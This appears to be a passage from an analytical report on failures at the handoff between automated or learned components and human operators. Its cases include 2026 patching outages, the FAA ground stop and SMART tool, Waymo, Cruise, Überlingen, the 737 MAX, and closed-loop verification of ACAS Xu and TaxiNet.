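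Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance described the same pressure to Forlini, saying staff don't always have time to test every update fully because attackers can exploit known flaws in the meantime. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, said the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". That would be a handoff failure in the full sense, since the model correctly reports a flaw and the approver assumes someone has checked what depends on the faulty code. But neither man claimed inside knowledge of a particular outage.

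The claim that patches had caused the outages came first from three anonymous sources. They told The Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the National Security Agency (NSA), in private talks with members of Congress, had blamed rushed fixes for temporarily overwhelming their systems. Stanciuc notes that her own outlet had not verified the report. Nobody outside those talks can check which outages the executives meant or how sure they were, though the sources may have been well placed.

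A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner then told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the outage of an internal NSA communications system and to the "banking outages". This claim is somewhat more credible because it comes from an identifiable office. But Warner is vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and his staff may have learned it from the same briefings, in which case it is not separate evidence.

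Warner was more careful when he spoke for himself. His *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Network Outages* (2026) discusses banks, technology companies and government systems together. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) reports that he called his assessment preliminary and said the evidence so far pointed to "legitimate efforts to secure our systems". He named no affected system and gave no technical findings. Thompson's *Warner on recent tech outages* (2026) reports that two days later he said there was "no evidence this is an AI-generated attack". That remark counts against an attack but leaves the explanation about patches open.

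The best evidence for the patching explanation is a statement by Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reported on November 24 that he attributed the recent banking problems to real-time AI cybersecurity patching. Moynihan spoke under his own name and is in a position to know what happened at his bank, but he is a much weaker source on other banks. He was also reassuring customers that their money was safe, and fixing security flaws is a more comfortable explanation than making a mistake, though both could be true.

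JPMorgan Chase gave a different explanation for the problems its customers had on November 16. In *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*, Bussewitz and Sweet (2026) report that the bank's spokesman blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system". He said that the problem was not systemic and that other banks had slow transactions only when dealing with Chase. If so, some of the apparently simultaneous trouble at several banks came from a single fault at Chase. The NSA said that its service had deteriorated during scheduled routine maintenance. IANS notes that the NSA did not attribute this to AI.

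Crosscheck's fact-check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (November 18, 2026) rated the claim about the briefings misleading. Crosscheck called a new systemic risk from AI-driven patching unproven and held that the official explanations contradicted the anonymous account. "Unproven" was right, but "contradicted" is too strong for the bank's and the NSA's explanations, because a patch can introduce a bug or expose an old one, and installing patches is a normal part of maintenance. JPMorgan did not say in its statement what set off the bug. However, "scheduled" and "routine" fit poorly with the rushed fixes that the sources described.

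Crosscheck also published its verdict six days before Betz reported Moynihan's explanation. On present evidence, AI tools clearly increased the patching load, and patches probably caused at least some trouble at Bank of America. The causes at JPMorgan and the NSA remain uncertain because neither has published a technical report identifying the change that came before the failure.

### The FAA ground stop and the limits of timing

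On Friday, November 13, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States. Stanciuc lists the stoppage with the Microsoft failure of the day before and the bank and NSA failures of the following week. It is now the best explained of these events, and it had nothing to do with flaws found by AI.

L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, had been replacing old copper lines with fiber-optic ones. On October 21, its technicians tried and failed to install a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. They returned on November 13. The router still would not configure properly because of a flaw in the fiber line, but a technician "ultimately forced it through", FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Bedford said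 this set off a cascade on a backup copper line and flooded the network with messages.

The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that connection attempts reached roughly 1,000 every four to five seconds. A modern website could easily handle that load, but it was enough to destabilize the FAA's aging equipment. Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centers that direct high-altitude traffic. At times both the primary and backup lines were affected, so the backup gave little protection.

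About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely, according to *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026). Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m. The FAA counted about 12,462 canceled flights but cautioned that the ground stop had not directly caused all of them.

The companies disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the switch from copper to fiber, and has asked the manufacturer to change its software. The manufacturer says the new router "functioned as it was configured by the installer". Both accounts could be true, because two routers can each work as specified and still flood a network when someone connects them in an unexpected way. Hanson notes that an earlier FAA outage, in 2009, delayed 820 flights, and that the Transportation Department's inspector general traced it to a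 router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, a predecessor of L3Harris.

None of these explanations involves AI, and officials had already denied a link to SMART, the agency's new AI tool. The router was part of a network upgrade that technicians had first attempted three weeks before the other outages. Someone who grouped the events by date would have counted the ground stop as evidence for the patching theory.

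Clusters also occur by chance. Suppose the United States averages 26 newsworthy outages a year, each independent of the others. The probability of four or more in a particular week is about 0.2 percent, but the probability that at least one week in the year has that many is about 9 percent. After a nationwide ground stop, journalists and customers are likely to notice smaller failures that they would normally ignore.

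Timing is an even weaker guide to the cause of an outage in a company that patches constantly. If a bank installs fixes every day, every outage comes within a day of a fix, even if a worn-out disk caused it. Changing something and watching the result gives better evidence. The FAA's network stabilized once L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a second suspect site, in Amarillo, Texas, which is good evidence that the flood came from one or both of them. A bank could similarly install the suspect patch on a test copy of its system and check whether the same failure occurs.

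### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic signals across much of the city, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road. The cars depend heavily on learned components, but they can send questions to remote staff, who answer without driving the car. The failure was in this confirmation procedure, which could not keep up with the cars' requests.

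In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars were designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, the normal rule for drivers in California, but would sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers in already congested streets. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and now needed to adapt them to a larger fleet.

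It is sensible for one uncertain car to ask for help, but the procedure failed because the power cut made many cars uncertain at once. Suppose a fleet has 500 cars, each of which normally sends one request every five hours. The usual load is 100 requests an hour, well below the 360 that the remote staff can answer. In a power cut, each car reaches a dark signal after every ten minutes of driving and asks for confirmation at one signal in five. The load is then 500 × 6 × 0.2 = 600 requests an hour.

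The backlog in this example would eventually level off, because a waiting car sends no new requests. With 200 of the 500 cars stopped, the other 300 would send 360 requests an hour, which is as many as the staff can answer. Each request would then take about 33 minutes to be answered. An answer that late may no longer be safe to act on, since the intersection could have changed since the car sent its request.

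A test with one car, or with a hundred cars that meet unrelated problems, would not reveal the surge of requests that a power cut can cause. Hiring enough staff for the worst hour of the year would work but would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. Waymo instead chose to reduce the number of requests by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. This removes most of the duplicated work, since one fact about the power supply replaces hundreds of nearly identical requests. It also removes a human check from some unusual intersections, so the cars would still need a way to request help when a signal is dark for some other reason or a police officer is directing traffic.

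## Deciding which system acts when they disagree

Waymo's cars waited at dark traffic signals because their design left the final decision to a person who could not always answer in time. When two parts of a system can reach different conclusions, someone has to decide in advance which one the system will act on. One part can override the other, one can advise the other, both can act at once, or a person can choose. Each arrangement works only if the people and systems involved get the information they need at the handoff.

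| Arrangement | Current mode | Time available | What the other system is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system overrides | Whether the override is switched on | Whether acting now can still help | Whether it has already begun to respond |
| One system advises | Whether the advice fits the present situation | When the advice goes out of date | Whether the receiver has accepted or refused it |
| Both act | Which controls each system can move | How quickly one can undo the other's action | Its latest command and the reason for it |
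| A person decides | What will happen if the person does nothing | How long until it happens | What each system recommends and on what evidence |

The default in the last row matters a great deal. When no answer came, a Waymo car waited, but a Patriot battery in automatic mode fired. Engineers who can't settle which system should act sometimes switch one off, as Uber did with Volvo's factory-installed automatic braking.

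### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and relied on learned components to recognize its surroundings. In January 2024, Cruise published two reports on what followed, one by the engineering firm Exponent on the technical cause and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company dealt with regulators.

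The taxi braked, but hit the woman at about 19 miles an hour and then stopped. It was programmed to stay where it was if the software detected a frontal impact, but to follow a fixed routine for a minor side impact and pull over so that it did not block traffic. Exponent found that the software had wrongly identified a side impact. The routine therefore drove the taxi forward, dragging the woman about 20 feet at around 7 miles an hour.

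One of the side cameras captured her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The taxi finally stopped because it detected something abnormal at one of its wheels, but it still had not detected that a person was underneath. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

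Claims Journal's opinion article *When AI Leaves the Screen, the Stakes Change* (2026) argues that the failure "did not sit neatly inside the AI". This is only partly right, because labelling the impact a side impact and missing the legs were both clear classification errors. But the pull-over routine then used the label for the impact's direction to decide that the car could move, and even a correct label would have been poor evidence that nobody was under the car.

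The threshold calculation for air defense crews also applies to the taxi. If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the taxi should stay put unless the chance that someone is trapped is below about one in 10,000. Under that rule, the routine would have needed its own evidence that the space beneath the car was clear. Without it, the routine could have waited for a remote worker to look at the camera images, since a stopped car can usually wait.

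In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software that chose the response to a collision.

The handoff of information from Cruise's staff to officials also failed. Quinn Emanuel found that the staff meant to rely on the video to show officials the dragging, but poor internet connections disrupted playback in some meetings, and the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise's first reports to federal regulators also omitted the dragging. The company later agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine, and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, according to Claims Journal.

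### Überlingen, 2002

At Cruise, one routine took control based on a single label. Late on July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided above Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. No learned component was involved, but two sources of advice had given one crew opposite instructions, and the crew's manuals did not make clear which to obey.

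Both aircraft carried TCAS, a rule-based collision-avoidance system. TCAS units on two approaching aircraft query each other about once a second. If a collision looks likely, they coordinate complementary maneuvers, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Neither unit receives the controller's instructions to the pilots. The German accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in their 2004 report.

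| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

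The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but another pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS instruction and also descended. Both aircraft had been at about 36,000 feet and they collided at 34,890, so if the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would have passed roughly 1,100 feet below it.

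Each instruction made sense on its own. The controller's instruction would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing had stayed level, but he did not know that the Boeing had just received a TCAS instruction to descend. His equipment did not show TCAS instructions, and he missed the Boeing crew's report because he was dealing with another aircraft. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual alert that would have warned him of the conflict, and controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the conflict developing could not reach him by telephone.

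The investigators found that the international rules, national rules and manuals for resolving such a conflict were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual described the controller's instructions and the crew's own lookout as the most important means of avoiding a collision. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control. Other passages told pilots to follow TCAS. A crew could reasonably conclude from the word "backup" that the controller took priority, but a backup that operates only after the main safeguard has failed should take priority when it operates.

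The investigators listed the Tupolev crew's maneuver against TCAS among the immediate causes, along with the controller's late reaction. They also blamed the Swiss air traffic company for tolerating one-person night shifts. The unclear rules were one of several causes, but the danger they posed was already known. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS, and about 100 people were hurt in the evasive maneuver.

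In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to maneuver even if a controller tells them something different, and that the controller must not interfere once a crew has reported one. A controller can see many aircraft and plan minutes ahead. But in the last half-minute before a possible collision, TCAS has fresher data and is the only system that instructs both aircraft together, so the rule gives it authority for just that period.

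A later version of TCAS also deals better with a crew that disobeys its instructions, because it can more often reverse them when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. In effect, it responds to the other aircraft's actual movement instead of relying on its crew to comply.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX jets struggled against software that was moving the same control surface they were. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The software, called MCAS, used hand-written rules and had no learned component.

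Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS turned the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS could not detect that the two sensors gave different readings.

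A single MCAS activation could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees nose-down in a little over nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt or reverse the movement with electric switches on the control column, but MCAS could activate again five seconds after they released the switches. If a pilot reversed only 1.5 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the stabilizer would be 1 degree further nose-down after each round, and 4 degrees after four rounds. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, mostly with success. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

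Boeing had relied on pilots as the safeguard, assuming that they would recognize an unwanted stabilizer movement within seconds and, if necessary, use two switches to cut power to the stabilizer motor, as an older checklist required. But the checklist described a stabilizer that moved continuously, while MCAS stopped whenever the pilots used their trim switches. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the flight manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know that such a system was moving the tail.

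The NTSB examined Boeing's assumption in its September 2019 recommendations. It found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the stabilizer movement alone. In the accidents, the bad sensor also made the control column vibrate and triggered warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had several apparent problems to sort out at once.

On the aircraft's previous flight, with the same faulty sensor, Lion Air pilots used the cutoff switches and landed safely with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit. Their success is some evidence for Boeing's assumption, but Boeing had counted on a much more reliable safeguard than one that sometimes works. The pilots' maintenance entry omitted the stabilizer trouble, and the next crew had to discover it again.

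The Ethiopian pilots had received Boeing's warning about MCAS, and they cut the electric power to the stabilizer. But the plane was flying so fast that the forces on the tail made the stabilizer too hard to turn back by hand. The pilots apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. American investigators agreed that it had played a central part but argued that the crew's handling of speed and procedures had also contributed.

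Boeing's corrected software compares both sensors and shuts MCAS off if they differ too much. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can't move the stabilizer so far that a pilot can no longer raise the nose with the control column. This last limit lets pilots counteract MCAS even if they misunderstand what is happening.

### US Navy drone-boat trials, 2025

Reuters reported two accidents with unmanned boats during US Navy tests off California in the summer of 2025. In one, a boat made by Saronic stalled, and a boat made by BlackSea Technologies ran into its side and vaulted over its deck. In the other, a BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, but rescuers pulled him out.

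One company had built the hull and its onboard controls, and others supplied the autonomy software that sent commands to those controls. A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the onboard systems and the outside software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

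This evidence is thin. "Breakdowns in communication" could mean a lost radio link, a late message or a command that the two sides understood differently, and the Navy has not published an investigation that settles which it was. The autonomy software may well have included learned components, but the published account does not establish that they malfunctioned. The pause in the contract shows that officials were worried, but it doesn't establish whose software was at fault.

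The towing accident illustrates why the outside software and the onboard controls must both register the boat's current mode. A boat under tow should have its engine locked out, whatever commands arrive. If only the people on the support boat know about the tow, the outside software can send an ordinary command to accelerate and the onboard controls can carry it out. Similarly, a stalled boat needs to signal to nearby boats that it can no longer get out of the way.

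### The FAA's SMART tool

The FAA gives its new planning tool, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), no direct authority over aircraft. The agency began using SMART around Washington, D.C., on September 21, 2026, and announced on November 10 that it was extending the tool to all 22 high-altitude control centers. Air Space Intelligence is developing SMART under a 12-year, $875 million contract that also covers a second system.

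The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a tool that uses AI to analyze airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other constraints. The tool predicts where traffic will exceed capacity and proposes routes and departure times, preferably before the flights leave. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that its roughly 200 data streams also include controller staffing. A system that makes such predictions very probably contains learned components, but the FAA's public description doesn't specify which models this one uses.

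Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that FAA specialists in Washington analyze the data and send a recommendation to the agency's national command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center passes it to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where local managers decide whether to adopt it. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

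Accounts differ on who can refuse the AI's recommendations. Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, quotes a New York Times report that controllers can "heed or ignore" them. BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026) reports the FAA's position that controllers have the final say. But if a local manager has already accepted a reroute, it reaches the controller as part of the facility's plan. The controller could surely still refuse to send two aircraft into conflict, but it is less clear whether they could refuse a reroute because the sector was too busy.

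The FAA reports that SMART helped reroute 180 flights in its first 50 days, or between three and four a day, and saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. The figures suggest that the tool can find better routes, but they don't include how many recommendations the staff rejected, whether rerouting these flights delayed others, or what the savings would have been with the FAA's existing planning tools.

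They are also weak evidence of safety. Even if none of the 180 reroutes caused a problem, the rate of problems per reroute could still be as high as about 1.7 percent, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence (3 divided by the number of trials). The real rate is probably far lower, because the controllers and TCAS are still there. But the sample is too small to reliably reveal a fault that appears once in a thousand reroutes, or one that appears only when a storm closes several routes together.

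More than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA on October 9 to pause SMART, complaining that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They had heard that some safety workers learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. They asked how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage, and whether anyone had waived a normal review step to meet the launch date. They also cited research on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations, especially when overworked. According to BigGo Finance, the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, says the FAA did not consult it on design, testing or implementation, and House Democrats have turned to the Government Accountability Office.

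The FAA's main answer is that SMART only makes recommendations and FAA staff decide. Graham (2026) reported on October 2, in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, that a conversation with the FAA's administrator had eased some of Representative Don Beyer's worries. A week later, Beyer joined the call for a pause. The lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any nationwide use. Ninety days from the launch would have ended on December 20, but the FAA announced the expansion after 50 days. Pope (2026) notes in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* that the announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

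The FAA is right that a planning tool is less dangerous than one that steers aircraft, because a bad reroute would normally have to get past a manager, a controller and the pilots before it could cause a collision. The more likely harm is indirect. A series of reasonable-looking reroutes could overload one sector and leave its controllers with less attention for each aircraft. The lawmakers have no evidence that this has happened, but they complain that the FAA has not shown them how it would find out. The FAA has not yet answered that complaint.

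### What a reviewer needs to see

Human approval can reduce risk only if the reviewer is more likely to reject a bad recommendation than a good one. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 of them are bad. A reviewer with good information rejects 80 percent of the bad ones and 5 percent of the good ones, letting 4 bad ones through and blocking 49 good ones. A reviewer who sees only the recommendation has no basis for telling good from bad. If this reviewer rejects 5 percent of all recommendations, 19 of the 20 bad ones get through.

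Adding reviewers helps only to the extent that they miss different errors. Three people who each independently miss a fifth of the bad recommendations would let through 0.8 percent of them, which is less than one in this example. If all three look at the same screen and it omits a fact they need, they will tend to miss the same four bad recommendations. SMART's recommendations pass through Washington, Warrenton and a local facility, and the local managers are the most likely to add something new because they know their own airspace and staff. A manager who assumes that two teams of specialists have already checked everything may add nothing, like the captain of the *Sides* when he deferred to the *Vincennes*.

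SMART might recommend sending twelve flights south around a thunderstorm because this "saves 10 minutes per flight." That explanation gives the manager a reason to agree but no way to spot a mistake. To spot one, the manager would need to see the age of the weather data, whether any data streams have dropped out, the expected traffic in the southern sector, the uncertainty of the forecast, and the number of controllers on duty. Seeing the next-best plan would also help, since a tool may rank one route above another by a margin much smaller than its usual error. At least some of this information should come from a source other than SMART, because a stale weather feed would make both the recommendation and any display built from the same feed misleading.

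SMART's recommendations can come hours or days ahead, and FLYING, an aviation magazine, reports that officials imagine predictions up to six months in advance. That leaves far more time for review than the Patriot crew had when it shot down the Tornado, which was about a minute. But SMART also updates its plans as conditions change. A manager who approves a plan in the morning needs to know if the afternoon's version is materially different, because the approval was for the earlier plan.

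The reviewer must also be free to reject the system's recommendations. If accepting one takes a single click and rejecting it requires a written explanation to headquarters, a busy manager will accept doubtful ones. The lawmakers asked how much weight staff should give SMART's advice compared with other factors, and telling staff to use their "final say" does not answer that question.

Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines, which uses a tool from the same company, were skeptical of it until managers persuaded them that it was a decision aid that would not "run rogue", according to OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026). Their acceptance may mean that they had good reason to trust the tool, or that they had begun to check it less carefully. An airline could tell which only by measuring how many bad suggestions dispatchers still caught.

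The approval rate alone won't show whether reviewers are checking the recommendations. If 2 percent of recommendations are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 98 percent and a reviewer who never looks approves 100 percent. A better test would be to add recommendations that experts know are bad to training sessions and count how many of them the reviewers reject. The FAA could draw on its own *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025), which covers the design of decision aids for air traffic control and traffic flow management, including tools that recommend plans.

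In daily operation, the FAA would need to record each recommendation, what the reviewer could see at the time, the decision and the outcome. The lawmakers asked whether such decisions go into the National Traffic Management Log or something similar. With a record of all four, investigators could check whether the rejected reroutes were worse than the accepted ones, and find cases where a manager accepted a plan that a controller then had to undo.

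## Components tested alone and then placed in a control loop

An air traffic manager can judge recommended reroutes one at a time, but a component that steers a vehicle produces a stream of outputs in a closed loop, where each output changes what its sensor detects next. An ordinary test set is a fixed collection of inputs with known right answers, so a mistake on one input can't affect the next. A component can therefore score well on the test set and still steer badly, and its score may not indicate how badly.

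### A steering loop with a late sensor

Suppose a driverless cart follows a painted line. At each step a controller measures the cart's offset from the line and steers back by *g* times that offset, so an offset of *x* becomes (1 − *g*)*x*. The offset shrinks as long as 1 − *g* lies between −1 and 1, so the loop is stable for any *g* between 0 and 2. With *g* = 1.2 the cart overshoots the line, but each step leaves only a fifth of the previous offset.

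The owner now replaces the old sensor with a camera and a learned component that reports every position exactly, but one step late. The controller corrects the previous offset instead of the present one:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ − *g* *x*ₜ₋₁

Substituting *x*ₜ = *z*ᵗ gives *z*² − *z* + *g* = 0. When *g* is between 0 and 1/4, the roots are real and the loop is stable. When *g* is above 1/4, both roots are complex with size √*g*, so the swings die away only if *g* is below 1. The delay has halved the safe range, and the old setting of 1.2 is now outside it. The table shows the offset in meters for a cart that starts 1 meter to the right of the line and was also there one step earlier.

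| Step | Old sensor | Learned sensor, one step late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −1.40 |
| 3 | −0.01 | −1.16 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.91 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −2.55 |
| 11 | 0.00 | 3.33 |

At step 1 the cart is already slightly left of the line, but the controller receives a reading of one meter to the right and steers it further left. The swings then roughly double in size every eight steps. A test that compared each image with the cart's position when the photograph was taken would give the learned sensor a perfect score. Lowering *g* makes the loop stable again but slower. Even at the best setting, 1/4, each step eventually leaves about half of the offset, compared with a fifth before the change.

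A constant measurement error, or bias, instead makes the cart settle off the line. If the sensor always reads half a meter too far right, the controller steers until the reading is zero, which leaves the cart half a meter left of the line. In general, a bias of *b* leaves the cart at −*b*, whatever the value of *g*.

Random errors of the same size do less harm. Suppose half the readings are 0.5 meters too far right and half are 0.5 meters too far left, in random order. Without a delay, the variance of the cart's position settles at *g*/(2 − *g*) times the variance of the readings. For *g* = 0.5, the cart stays centered on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.29 meters. The average size of the error on a test set is 0.5 meters in both cases.

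*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's error rate as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. In a closed loop, those probabilities depend partly on the network's earlier outputs. For example, if a cart swings three meters from the line, its camera photographs places that may hardly appear in the test set. Bensalem and colleagues therefore want engineers to analyze the whole system as well as the learned component.

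### Collision avoidance with ACAS Xu

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system aboard both aircraft at Überlingen, tells pilots only to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft in the planned successor family ACAS X, can also command turns. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains how an early version of ACAS Xu came to include neural networks.

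The designers described an encounter by seven variables, including the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, both speeds and the previous advisory. For each combination of values, a computer scored five possible advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which requires no turn. The aircraft follows the advisory with the highest score. The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after the designers thinned it out, the table held 600 million scores and needed more than 2 gigabytes, while older certified aircraft computers required one smaller than about 120 megabytes. Certifying new computers is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce the scores, which cut the storage by a factor of about 1,000.

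Small errors in the scores can change the advisory, because the best two are often nearly equal. Julian and colleagues therefore penalized the networks more for scoring the best advisory too low or another one too high. With an ordinary penalty, the networks reproduced the table's turn advisories 72 to 74 percent of the time. The uneven penalty raised that to between 90 and 94 percent. The researchers also tested the networks in a closed loop, simulating millions of encounters with noisy sensors, and found that they did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency.

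Much of the later research went back to testing the networks alone. A typical requirement is that a network command a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes ten such properties, which make 186 problems across the 45 ACAS Xu networks. A proof of one of these properties covers a single output, so it doesn't establish that a turn now, followed by the networks' commands over the next minute, keeps the aircraft apart.

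Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, searched the closed loop for collisions by starting from a collision and working backward. They assumed ideal conditions, with perfect sensors, an intruder flying straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that obeys every advisory exactly and immediately.

1. Take every situation in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude, and divide these situations into about 1.27 million small groups by position, speed, heading and previous advisory.
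2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier positions, speeds and headings to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep only the cases in which the networks would have commanded the turn that led to the collision.
4. Repeat until no cases remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system has not yet begun to act.
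5. Replay any complete path with the original networks and no rounding. If the collision disappears, use a finer grid.

The search usually found a real collision path in less than a minute. In one encounter, a slow aircraft began turning as soon as a fast intruder came within range but could not get out of the way in time. A longer range might fix that. In a more worrying encounter, the aircraft was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the networks turned it back into that path.

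The collision in a third encounter looks like a handoff failure inside the system. The networks receive the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, both of which mean "directly behind". A few seconds before the collision, the angle jumped from one end of this range to the other, and the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran consider the jump a strong candidate for the cause.

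They then looked for conditions in which the system was safe. With the two aircraft's speeds fixed at about 120 and 110 knots, they proved in a minute that the version with rounded inputs had no collisions. Testing it only at those speeds would therefore have found no collisions. When they let the intruder fly at any speed in the design range, the proof succeeded only for an aircraft flying at 1,000 feet a second (about 590 knots) or more, which is faster than airliners normally cruise.

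Random simulation was much less effective at finding the collisions. In batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal assumptions, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions when both aircraft stayed at one altitude. When the altitudes were converging, the average was 0.07 per batch, so about 93 percent of batches would contain none. The rarity of these collisions also explains how Julian and colleagues could measure better average safety in networks that cause some collisions, since the average improves if a system prevents more collisions than it causes.

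These results do not show that a fielded version of ACAS Xu is unsafe. The networks compress an early prototype, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes related open-source networks as proofs of concept. According to the same paper, ACAS Xu itself chooses advisories using scores from a mathematical model of the encounter. Bak and Tran searched the networks but not the original table, so they cannot say how many of the collisions the compression introduced. The slow aircraft might have been hit under the table's advisories too. The search also does not give a collision rate, because it treats rare combinations of speeds the same as common ones.

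The ideal assumptions make the result more damaging for these particular networks, because they rule out sensor noise and slow pilots as explanations. As a remedy, Bak and Tran suggest rounding the real system's inputs, as their search did. The system would then behave like a large table again, and engineers could check every entry.

### TaxiNet

The ACAS Xu networks receive a few numbers. A camera image contains many thousands, and no equation gives the exact picture a camera will take from a given spot, so nobody can work backward through it in the same way. This problem applies to TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system. TaxiNet uses images from a camera on an aircraft to estimate the aircraft's distance from the taxiway center line in meters and its angle from that line in degrees. A conventional controller then uses these estimates to steer.

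Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, tested the network on 11,108 images from their industry partner. The average error was 1.185 meters in position and 7.86 degrees in heading. To make the loop simple enough to analyze, they sorted positions into five bands and headings into three. According to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), the central band extends 1.6 meters to each side of the line, the outer bands end at 8 meters, and "straight" means within about 12 degrees. The network chose the correct position band for 62 percent of images and the correct heading band for 70 percent. Heading results varied widely around the average.

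| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (2,101 images) | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight (7,035 images) | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

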